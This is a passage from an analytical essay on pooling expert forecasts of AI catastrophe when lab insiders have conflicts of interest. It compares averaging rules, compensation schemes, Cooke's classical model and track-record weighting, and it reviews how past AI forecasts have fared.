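| Average of log-odds, answers from 0.0001% to 99.9999% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 93.4% |
| Average of log-odds, answers from 1% to 99% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 47.2% |

The mean is much easier to push up than down because the honest answers are close to zero. The insiders' answers add up to 9 percentage points, so lowering them all to 0% takes only 0.9 points off the mean, while raising them all to 100% adds 29.1 points. A plain mean therefore gives a panel reasonable protection if its only worry is that insiders will hide a danger.

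That protection can still fail when the pooled forecast is near a trigger. In the earlier example, where insiders privately put the risk at 8%, three answers of 0% lower the mean to 8%, so the 10% trigger doesn't fire.

The average of log-odds is the easiest to manipulate because log-odds have no lower limit. If the insider who said 2% switches to 0.0001%, that answer falls by 9.9 in log-odds. The average of ten answers then falls by 0.99, which lowers the pooled forecast from 7.3% to 2.8%. The panel could not dismiss 0.0001% as absurd, because it was the XPT superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2030. Limiting answers to between 1% and 99% reduces the problem, but on a question like that one it would also stop honest forecasters from saying what they believe.

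Outsiders can also have motives to skew their answers, in the opposite direction from insiders. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, studied people who know each other's leanings and whose answers are averaged. Each person exaggerates, then exaggerates more to offset the other side, and only a limit on the allowed answers stops the escalation. The average loses information because people with different beliefs give the same extreme answer. The people least likely to hit the limit do best.

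When probabilities are small, forecasters who want a high pooled number have far more room to exaggerate than those who want a low one. Suppose the insider who said 2% wants a pooled mean of 8%, and the outsider who said 20% wants 12%. The outsider can get 12% by saying 51%. If the insider then drops from 2% to 0%, the outsider can restore the 12% mean by saying 53%, and the insider can't go any lower. On a panel that includes both committed campaigners and lab employees, a plain mean can be expected to favor the campaigners.

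### Why the median resists manipulation

An insider who wants a low pooled forecast, and whose answer is already below the median, gains nothing by going lower. The median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. In the trigger example, the median is 9% whether the three insiders say 8% or 0%. They could move it only by answering above it, which would raise it.

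Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting on a scale where each voter has a favorite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. He proved that the voting rules that treat everyone alike, never choose an outcome that everyone would want to change, and never reward a false vote are all based on the median.

Moulin's theorem is about preferences, so it counts a vote as honest if it names the voter's favorite outcome. An insider who believes the risk is 8% but would like the government to act on 2% votes honestly by saying 2%. The median limits the damage from this motive, because the insider has no reason to go further and say 0.0001%, but it doesn't reveal the insider's actual estimate of 8%.

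The median is also slightly less protected against adjusted answers when the number of forecasters is even. The two middle answers here are 8% and 10%, so the person who said 8% can lower the median from 9% to 7.5% by saying 5%. A panel can prevent this by having an odd number of forecasters, or by deciding in advance to use the lower or the higher of the two middle answers.

The median's more serious weakness is that it limits the influence of a well-informed minority even when they are right. Suppose the three insiders have seen an internal test that convinces them the risk is 60%, and they say so. The mean rises to 26% and the average of log-odds to 20.3%, but the median is only 13.5%, the same as if they had said 16% or 100%. Insiders with decisive evidence can move the median no further than the same number of dishonest insiders could, because the panel sees only their numbers.

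The median also depends on who is in the majority. With six insiders and seven outsiders, the insiders can move the median anywhere within the range of the outsiders' answers, 5% to 20%. With eight insiders, they can move it anywhere from 0 to 100%. A panel that relies on the median should therefore keep insiders well below half of the pool, and it should count people with the same motive as one group even if they work for different labs.

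### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the lowest and highest answers and averages the rest. It uses more of the forecasts than the median does, but it protects the pool only if the panel drops at least one answer from each end for every person colluding. If the panel drops only one from each end of the ten-person pool, three insiders can still raise the result to 34.4%.

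A false answer can still shift the trimmed mean after the panel drops it, because it takes the place of another answer that would have been dropped. If the panel drops the three highest and three lowest answers, and the insider who said 2% switches to 100%, the panel drops the 100% but now keeps an outsider's 12% and drops another outsider's 5%. The trimmed mean rises from 8.3% to 10%.

LIBOR, once a leading benchmark for interest rates, was a trimmed mean of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow. Trimming did not keep it safe, and Rausser and colleagues note that charges of manipulation against the contributing banks led to huge settlements. A bank could gain from a very small change in the benchmark, and an insider may likewise need to move a pooled forecast only slightly, such as from 10.1% to 9.9%.

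Trimming is also a poor substitute for excluding insiders, because it removes answers from both ends. When everyone in the pool is honest, dropping the three lowest and three highest answers removes all three insiders, but also the three most worried outsiders. The trimmed mean is 8.3%, below the plain mean of 8.9%, while excluding only the insiders gives 11.4%.

### What theory says about hostile experts

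*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) makes a mathematical case for trimming under fairly strict assumptions. Some experts in the pool are honest, and the others are hostile and may report anything. The hostile experts know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in ways the panel doesn't know. Every expert answers only yes or no, and the panel turns the answers into a probability.

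Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the rule's expected loss minus the loss of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. If the loss is the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops as many answers from each end as there are hostile experts. With ten experts, three of them hostile, the panel drops three yeses and three noes and uses the share of yeses among the other four answers as its forecast.

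The result holds only if the hostile share of the pool is below a certain limit. Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening and honest experts are right 80% of the time. Guo and Kong's formula then puts the limit at 37.5%. If 30% of the pool is hostile, the worst-case regret is 0.35, compared with 0.20 if everyone is honest. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to one in six. Above the limit, the panel can do no better than give the same answer whatever the experts say.

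Under squared error, the basis of the Brier score, the best forecast is more cautious. If three of ten experts are hostile and the others are right 80% of the time, it is only 65% even when all ten say yes. To calculate that figure, the panel must know how common the event is and how accurate honest experts are. If it knows neither, it can't improve on always answering 50%.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image-recognition models, to which they added hostile ones that always contradicted the honest majority. A plain average got much worse as the number of hostile models grew, while a majority vote held up well. But the honest models were about 85% accurate, so most of them were usually right, which nobody can assume of people forecasting an AI catastrophe.

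Another reason the theory fits AI risk poorly is that it assumes a yes from an honest expert makes the event more likely than not. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and experts are right 80% of the time, a yes raises the chance only to about 31%. The proof that trimming is best does not cover such a warning.

When experts can report any probability, the results are much worse. Guo and Kong imagine a pool in which one honest expert knows the truth and the other honest experts know only that the chance is 50%. If the informed expert says 100%, a single hostile expert can say 0%. Whoever pools the answers then sees one at each extreme and the rest at 50%. They would see the same if the truth were the opposite, so they can do no better than answer 50%.

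A similar situation could arise at a lab if one employee who has seen alarming test results says 90%, a colleague with a motive to understate the risk says 0.1%, and the outsiders have seen nothing. The panel can't tell which employee to believe by using a different averaging method. It needs evidence that it can check, such as the test results.

Protecting a pooled forecast against liars also conflicts with making the best use of honest forecasters. In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give the example of two weather forecasters who start from a 30% chance of rain. Each then sees separate evidence that raises the chance to 50%. Together, the evidence raises it to 70%, so a panel that trusts both forecasters should settle on a number higher than either forecast, while a panel that suspects one of them of lying should stay closer to its earlier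 estimate. A panel therefore has to judge how likely insiders are to lie before it can choose a method, and it can't work that out from the forecasts alone.

### Paying insiders to be truthful

A panel could try to remove the motive for false answers instead of limiting the damage they do. In Boutilier's simplest compensation rule, the decision maker pays experts whatever they lose when the decision goes against their interests. The employee with $10 million of lab shares would lose $1 million if a trigger fired, so the panel would promise to pay the employee $1 million in that case.

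This rule is attractive for AI risk partly because the panel can settle the payment when the government acts, without waiting until 2100 to see whether there is a catastrophe. But while it removes the employee's reason to lie, it gives them no financial reason to think carefully or tell the truth, because they end up with the same amount of money whatever forecast they give. Boutilier therefore adds a reward for accuracy, which the panel can't calculate until the question resolves.

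Cost is another obstacle. Boutilier finds that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts, so a hundred such employees could cost $100 million. A government would also find it hard to defend compensating lab employees because its own safety rule lowered the value of their shares.

The panel must also know each stake accurately. It can count shares, but it can't easily put a price on a promotion or on loyalty to colleagues. If its low and high estimates of each possible gain or loss differ by up to $200,000, insiders may still gain up to $200,000 by lying, even under the better of the two versions of the rule that Boutilier analyzes.

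An accuracy prize could discourage insiders from using that opportunity, but it would have to be very large. With a prize of *M* dollars based on the Brier score, shifting a forecast by *d* costs the insider *Md*² on average. When $200,000 is at stake, keeping the shift below 10 percentage points takes a prize of $20 million, and keeping it below 1 point takes $2 billion. Boutilier notes that the penalty has to be steep only near the trigger, where a false answer can change the decision. That would make the scheme cheaper, but insiders would still have to care about a payment that may be decades away.

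Two of Boutilier's other suggestions cost less. The decision maker can keep the threshold secret, so that an insider who believes the risk is 12% doesn't know whether saying 9% would prevent action. This weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, and a government that wants to commit itself in advance can't use it, because it has to publish its threshold. Alternatively, the decision maker can make the chance of action rise gradually with the forecast instead of jumping at 10%. If the reward for accuracy is large enough, honesty can then be an insider's best choice, but the government will sometimes act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should.

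Boutilier also advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests match their own or whose stakes are small, which for AI risk mostly means outsiders.

### Rewarding insiders with influence

Some forecasters care more about being listened to than about money. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who want as much weight in the pool as possible. The experts forecast a long series of events, and after each one the pool multiplies each expert's weight by a number that is smaller the further off their forecast was.

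Whether experts tell the truth depends on how the pool measures error. With squared error, honesty maximizes an expert's expected weight. It also maximizes the total expected weight of a group that colludes, because that total is highest when each member's expected weight is highest. With absolute error, an expert who believes an event has a 49% chance does best to say 0%. In the ten-person pool, nobody puts the risk above 20%, so all ten would say 0% despite their different estimates, and the pooled forecast would also be 0%.

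Roughgarden and Schrijvers also show that this damage is partly unavoidable. When experts are honest, a pool that chooses its predictions partly at random can do almost as well as the best single expert over a long series. When experts are selfish and error is measured as absolute error, no natural method guarantees this. The best method they found that keeps experts truthful has an expected error of up to 2.62 times the best expert's.

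Later work is more encouraging. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) designed methods that give experts no reason to misreport their beliefs and that, over time, perform about as well as the best expert. They proved this only for experts who think one event ahead. For experts who plan further, they found a truthful method whose shortfall against the best expert shrank in tests, but they did not prove that it always does. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the approach to choosing several experts at once, as a forecasting competition might.

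All these methods need a long series of events that resolve. They could work for quarterly questions about AI benchmarks or security incidents. Squared error is an easy choice of scoring rule for those questions, and it would keep colleagues from the same lab honest if they cared only about influence. The methods can't adjust anyone's weight in a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 until it is too late to be useful.

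They also assume that experts want influence for its own sake. An insider with $1 million at stake wants influence in order to use it, perhaps only once. Lying then would lose the insider some weight on later questions, but that matters little once the lie has stopped the trigger. Any scheme that gives insiders weight for a good track record is open to the same abuse.

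## Weighting forecasters by track record

Track-record weighting weights insiders by the accuracy of their past forecasts, not by their employer. An OpenAI engineer with a good record counts for more than a professor with a poor one, and a lab employee who only repeats their company's position loses influence without anyone having to prove bias. But a panel on AI risk can score people only on small questions, and there is little evidence so far that people who do well on those forecast catastrophes more reliably.

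### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began to develop in the late 1980s. Researchers have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. The formulas below come from *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

Experts first answer a set of test questions, often about ten, from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. On an AI panel, a test question might ask for the top score on a benchmark at the end of the year. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one they think the true answer has a 95% chance of exceeding, one it has a 50% chance of exceeding, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

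The three numbers split the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range and *p* is the probability the expert gave it, the analyst adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges and multiplies by 2*N*:

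*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

A range that contains no true answers adds nothing to *T*, and a worse fit gives a larger *T*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this probability in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an insider, a professor and a superforecaster each answer ten questions about AI progress. Five true answers fall in each of the insider's two middle ranges, so *T* is 20 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 2.1, and the calibration score is 0.55. The superforecaster expected slower progress and gave high values that four of the ten answers exceed, so *T* is 11.8 and the score is 0.008.

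Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a scale wide enough to include everyone's numbers and the true answer. If *r* is the share of the scale that a range covers, the expert's information score on that question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The table uses these values as the three forecasters' averages.

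| Forecaster | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 62% |
| Professor | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Superforecaster | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 | 1.15 | 0.009 | 0% |

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Each remaining expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table uses a cut-off of 0.05, but in practice the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions. Cooke included a cut-off because without one, experts could sometimes raise their expected score by misstating their beliefs. With it, experts maximize their expected score in the long run by stating what they believe, at least on the test questions.

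If the three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, 12% and 10%, their mean is 8.3%, but the weights in the table give 6.4%. The superforecaster's 10% has no effect. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes this feature of the model as excluding experts whose performance falls below a threshold. A conflict-of-interest rule would also exclude insiders, but the model excludes forecasters for bad forecasts, whether they are insiders or outsiders.

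The cut-off can also leave few people in the pool. Of 530 experts in studies since 2006, only 140 had a calibration score of at least 0.05. At that rate, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would leave two or three members of a ten-person pool. The analyst's preferred cut-off sometimes gives all the weight to the best expert. If that person works for a lab, the pooled forecast is one insider's opinion.

### Performance weights against equal weights

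The early evidence for the classical model was weaker than it looked. The model scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the researchers measured success with the same formula and questions they had used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found a similar advantage in 32 of 33 later studies when they reused the test questions in this way. They add that a true test on new questions is rarely possible.

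Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, avoided part of this problem by setting the weights on some questions and scoring the pooled forecast on others. In a study with ten test questions, they set the weights using eight and scored the forecast on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen by chance less than once in five million tries.

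This is good evidence that the weights help, although success was still measured with Cooke's own formula. The improvement came from narrower ranges, because calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights. The weights help less when people want a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues' figures imply that the typical error of such guesses was only about 13% larger with equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth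 of the panels.

Identifying the better experts from ten questions is harder. For a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions were used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's criticism, including their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

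Performance weights are most useful when some members of the pool are very bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on groups of AI models answering questions. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models. Organizers who choose a panel's members carefully therefore have less to gain from scoring them.

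Scoring AI forecasters is also difficult because many of the obvious test questions depend on the pace of AI progress. Cooke's calibration score assumes that the true answers are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when the answers share a cause, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

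In the worked example, the superforecaster's four misses may all come from one mistake, expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. If the ten questions provide only as much information as five independent ones, a simple version of Calleo's correction halves *T*. The superforecaster's calibration score then rises from 0.008 to 0.12, above the cut-off, and their weight rises from zero to 17%. Asking more questions about benchmarks won't solve the problem. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than about 15 independent ones.

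### Who has been right about AI

The most direct comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. A panel that weighted the groups by their overall record would therefore have given them almost equal weight.

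The questions on AI benchmarks look very different. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One natural way to update weights is to multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. After four questions, the experts would have about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But all four outcomes reflect the same fast progress in language models. If they count as a single independent question, the experts would have about 2.8 times the superforecasters' weight. So the same four results could justify either nearly ignoring the superforecasters or just giving them less weight.

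The experts may also have been right partly because they tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. On climate questions, that tendency made experts less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. These were different experts, but the pattern suggests that optimism, as well as insight, can produce a good record on one fast-moving technology.

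Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

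Later forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts. A reader commented that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so one or two problems could change a forecaster's record a lot.

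In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Most people did not expect AI to be able to do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability until the end of 2026, but it could by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

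Expertise did not prevent large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

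Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. In March 2025, Todd argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so he has a reason to favor a finding that others were too cautious, but he also publishes his own misses. He notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet, so people who underestimated progress in capabilities did not underestimate everything about AI.

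People with more aggressive views are not always less accurate on benchmarks than cautious ones, or more so. The research group Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI, forecast progress during 2025. Their median forecasts for the year's end were often close:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
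| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This suggests that a year of scored questions may not show which group to believe about the next decade.

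The direction of forecasters' errors has also varied over time. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. A panel that sets weights from the results of 2025 and 2026 will favor people who expected fast progress, and it may have to reverse those weights if progress slows.

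None of these comparisons scored lab employees and outsiders on the same questions. The XPT combined experts with different employers, and the company leaders in Todd's comparison chose what to predict and when. The leaders' record is therefore weak evidence about how well an ordinary lab engineer would forecast on a panel.

### Scoring what company leaders have said

Company leaders score much worse in public tallies than in Todd's assessment. In September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 well-known predictions, five of which had settled. Four were misses, by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The only hit was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, who predicted that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

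Whether Hinton's prediction about radiologists counts as a miss depends on how it is graded. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. But Hinton's prediction was about how well AI would perform, and hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if AI read scans better than they did. His advice to stop training them was clearly bad, but judging his forecast of AI's abilities would require comparing AI with radiologists in 2021.

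The hit has a similar problem, because the ledger describes Yudkowsky's prediction as one side of a bet against Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. A bet shows only that one person thought the event more likely than the other did. If one said 20% and the other said 5%, and the event happened, the first made the better forecast, even though both expected it not to happen. A panel needs the probabilities to score the forecasts properly.

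A list of yes-or-no verdicts also doesn't show how late a prediction was. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which came true 29 years late. Under Todd's rule, a company leader's six-month forecast might come true up to a year late. A tally based on deadlines counts both as failures, although the second could still be very useful to someone planning for the next two years.

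The choice of predictions matters even more. The archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so nobody on it can have a success. The ledger selects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably more extreme than most of what the same people say. It also has so few entries that small changes to the list can greatly change the success rate. The AI Forecast Ledger's August issue had 12 predictions instead of 11. Todd writes that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt correctly predicted in July 2025 that AI would make the kind of progress in mathematics that most researchers did not expect for decades. Adding that one forecast would raise the ledger's success rate from one in five to one in three.

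Even careful scorers can get different results from the same predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress toward superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They got that figure by averaging over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and taking the median gave 84%. They later revised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in. Even this aggressive scenario underestimated how much the leading company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

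A panel can avoid most of these problems by having insiders and outsiders give probabilities for the same questions before anyone knows the results. It should also choose the scoring rule in advance.

If the results then show a steady bias, the panel can correct for it instead of cutting the insiders' weight. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes a group of experts' median forecasts beside versions adjusted for the pessimism they had shown earlier. Todd's rule is a rough correction of the same type. If events usually happen up to a year later than leaders predict, a panel can add that delay and still use the leaders' forecasts.

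### From small questions to catastrophe

The XPT was designed partly to find out whether people who forecast well in the short run agree about long-run risks, and so far they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

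Despite this result, short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The institute measured skill on only 38 resolved questions, and a noisy measure makes any real correlation look smaller. Good forecasters may also disagree about catastrophe because they have different evidence. But if accurate forecasters are as divided as everyone else, giving them more weight won't settle the disagreement between those who say 0.4% and those who say 3%.

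The rule that nothing ever changes shows how large a step it is from accuracy on short-run questions to accuracy about extinction. The rule did at least as well as individual participants on the XPT's short-run questions, so a panel that scored it like a person would have given it a respectable weight. Yet it implies a 0% chance of human extinction. Its record comes from questions where the usual thing happened, which is no evidence about whether something unprecedented will happen. A superforecaster who relies heavily on base rates could have a good record for much the same reason.

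A stake in a lab can push an insider's forecasts of capabilities up and their forecasts of catastrophe down. When progress is fast, excessive optimism about benchmarks looks like skill. The panel then gives that insider more weight, even though the same optimism makes their forecast of catastrophe too low. Track-record weighting could therefore increase the influence of the bias it was supposed to penalize.

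A panel can allow for its doubts by moving everyone's weight partway back toward equality. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that success on the test questions carries over to questions about catastrophe, it can take one fifth of the classical model's result and four fifths of the simple mean. In the worked example, this lowers the insider's weight from 62% to 39% and gives a pooled forecast of 8.0%, close to the simple mean of 8.3%. The track record is much more relevant to a question about next year's benchmarks, so there the panel could stay close to the classical model's weights.

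A panel could also improve its test questions by asking about cyberattacks, loss-of-control incidents and safety failures as well as benchmarks, and by choosing questions likely to resolve within a year or two. Epoch AI's survey included a few questions of this sort. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI raised it that year. But a lab's own risk rating is a poor test for its employees, since some of them may help to decide it. A panel should use incidents that an outside body records.

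More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute plans to check at that point whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views on existential risk, which would be more informative than a comparison based on three-year questions.

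### A hundred honest answers

Even a perfect record can't show what an insider will do when a lot of money depends on the answer. For example, an insider might answer a hundred small questions honestly and very accurately, and earn 40% of the weight in a ten-person pool. The next question is about a catastrophe, and a government will act if the pooled forecast exceeds 10%. The other nine forecasters average 11%. The insider believes the risk is 12% but wants to prevent the action.

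With equal weights, the insider would have to answer below 1% to bring the mean under 10%, and such a low number might attract attention. If a good record gives the insider 40% of the weight, any answer below 8.5% is enough. The insider can then lie by saying 8%, which looks reasonable and makes the pooled forecast 9.8%.

The scoring system does almost nothing to deter an insider from understating the risk. If they believe it is 12% but report 8%, they worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0016 on that question, and their average over all 101 questions by only 0.000016. If the question is about 2100, nobody will calculate the score in time for it to matter. Cooke's model rewards honesty on the test questions, but it doesn't score the forecast the panel wants.

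The panel can't learn much about the insider's character from the hundred honest answers, either. Suppose one insider in five would shade an answer when enough money was at stake. All five would answer the small questions honestly, because lying would gain them nothing and reduce their weight. After a hundred questions, the chance that a given insider would shade the important one is still one in five. Few people would plan this so patiently, but an insider could do the same thing unintentionally. They may think clearly about benchmarks and be sincerely unable to believe that their own work could kill people.

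A limit on individual weights reduces the danger. If no forecaster can have more than 15% of the weight, the insider has to give a forecast below about 4.3% to stop the action, roughly a third of the probability they believe. The drawback is that the limit also reduces the influence of an exceptional forecaster.

The panel could also include test questions on which insiders have something to lose, such as whether a regulator will fine their company this year. If an insider says 20% on questions where the true chance is 30%, the outcomes will eventually reveal the bias. But the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions, and few panels will have that many.

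Insiders are easier to compare with outsiders who have done equally well on benchmarks. If the insiders in such a comparison put the chance of catastrophe at 4% and the outsiders put it at 11%, a difference in general forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The insiders may know something reassuring, or their forecasts may be lower because of their stake or because people who join labs tend to be less worried about the risk. The panel can't tell which from the insiders' track record, and using that record to weight their forecasts in a single pooled number would hide the disagreement.

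## Reporting insiders and outsiders separately

A panel that publishes separate numbers for outsiders and insiders, such as the ten-person pool's 11.4% and 3%, leaves the reader, or whoever writes the trigger, to decide how much weight to give insiders' forecasts.

### What the second number adds

The whole pool's mean of 8.9% doesn't show which group is more worried. It could also come from outsiders who average 6.1% and insiders who average 15.5%, in which case the people closest to the models would be more alarmed. A government should look into either disagreement, but it would ask why lab staff are so calm if their estimates are lower than outsiders', and what they have seen if their estimates are higher.

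Reporting two means also lets readers apply their own discount. If a reader gives insiders a share *w* of the weight, the pooled forecast is 11.4% minus 8.4*w* percentage points. The forecast is 8.9% when *w* is 30%, the insiders' share of the panel, and 10.2% when *w* is 15%. It crosses the 10% trigger when *w* is about 17%. A panel could publish that figure too and let people argue about whether insiders deserve more or less weight.

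The arithmetic doesn't work with medians. The outsiders' median is 10% and the insiders' is 3%, but readers couldn't calculate the whole pool's median of 9% from those two figures. A panel that prefers medians should also publish the anonymous individual forecasts, or at least enough of the distribution for readers to recombine the groups.

When two groups' forecasts are very far apart, a pooled number may not match anyone's view. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended at 20% and 0.12%. The mean of those two numbers is 10%, while averaging them in log-odds gives 1.7%. The pooled result depends heavily on the averaging method, and a reader who saw only that result wouldn't know how far apart the two sides were.

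Separate numbers can also show which group has changed its mind. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved, which a pooled average would not have shown.

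### Lab staff in LEAP

LEAP, the largest continuing panel of this kind, shows how few insiders an organizer may end up with. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

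Another 21 members of the industry group had worked on leading models or were at other large or well-funded AI companies, and the rest came from elsewhere in the industry, so the group is a poor stand-in for insiders. LEAP also sorts people by employer and field, not by what they own, so an economist who owns a lot of Alphabet stock counts as an economist.

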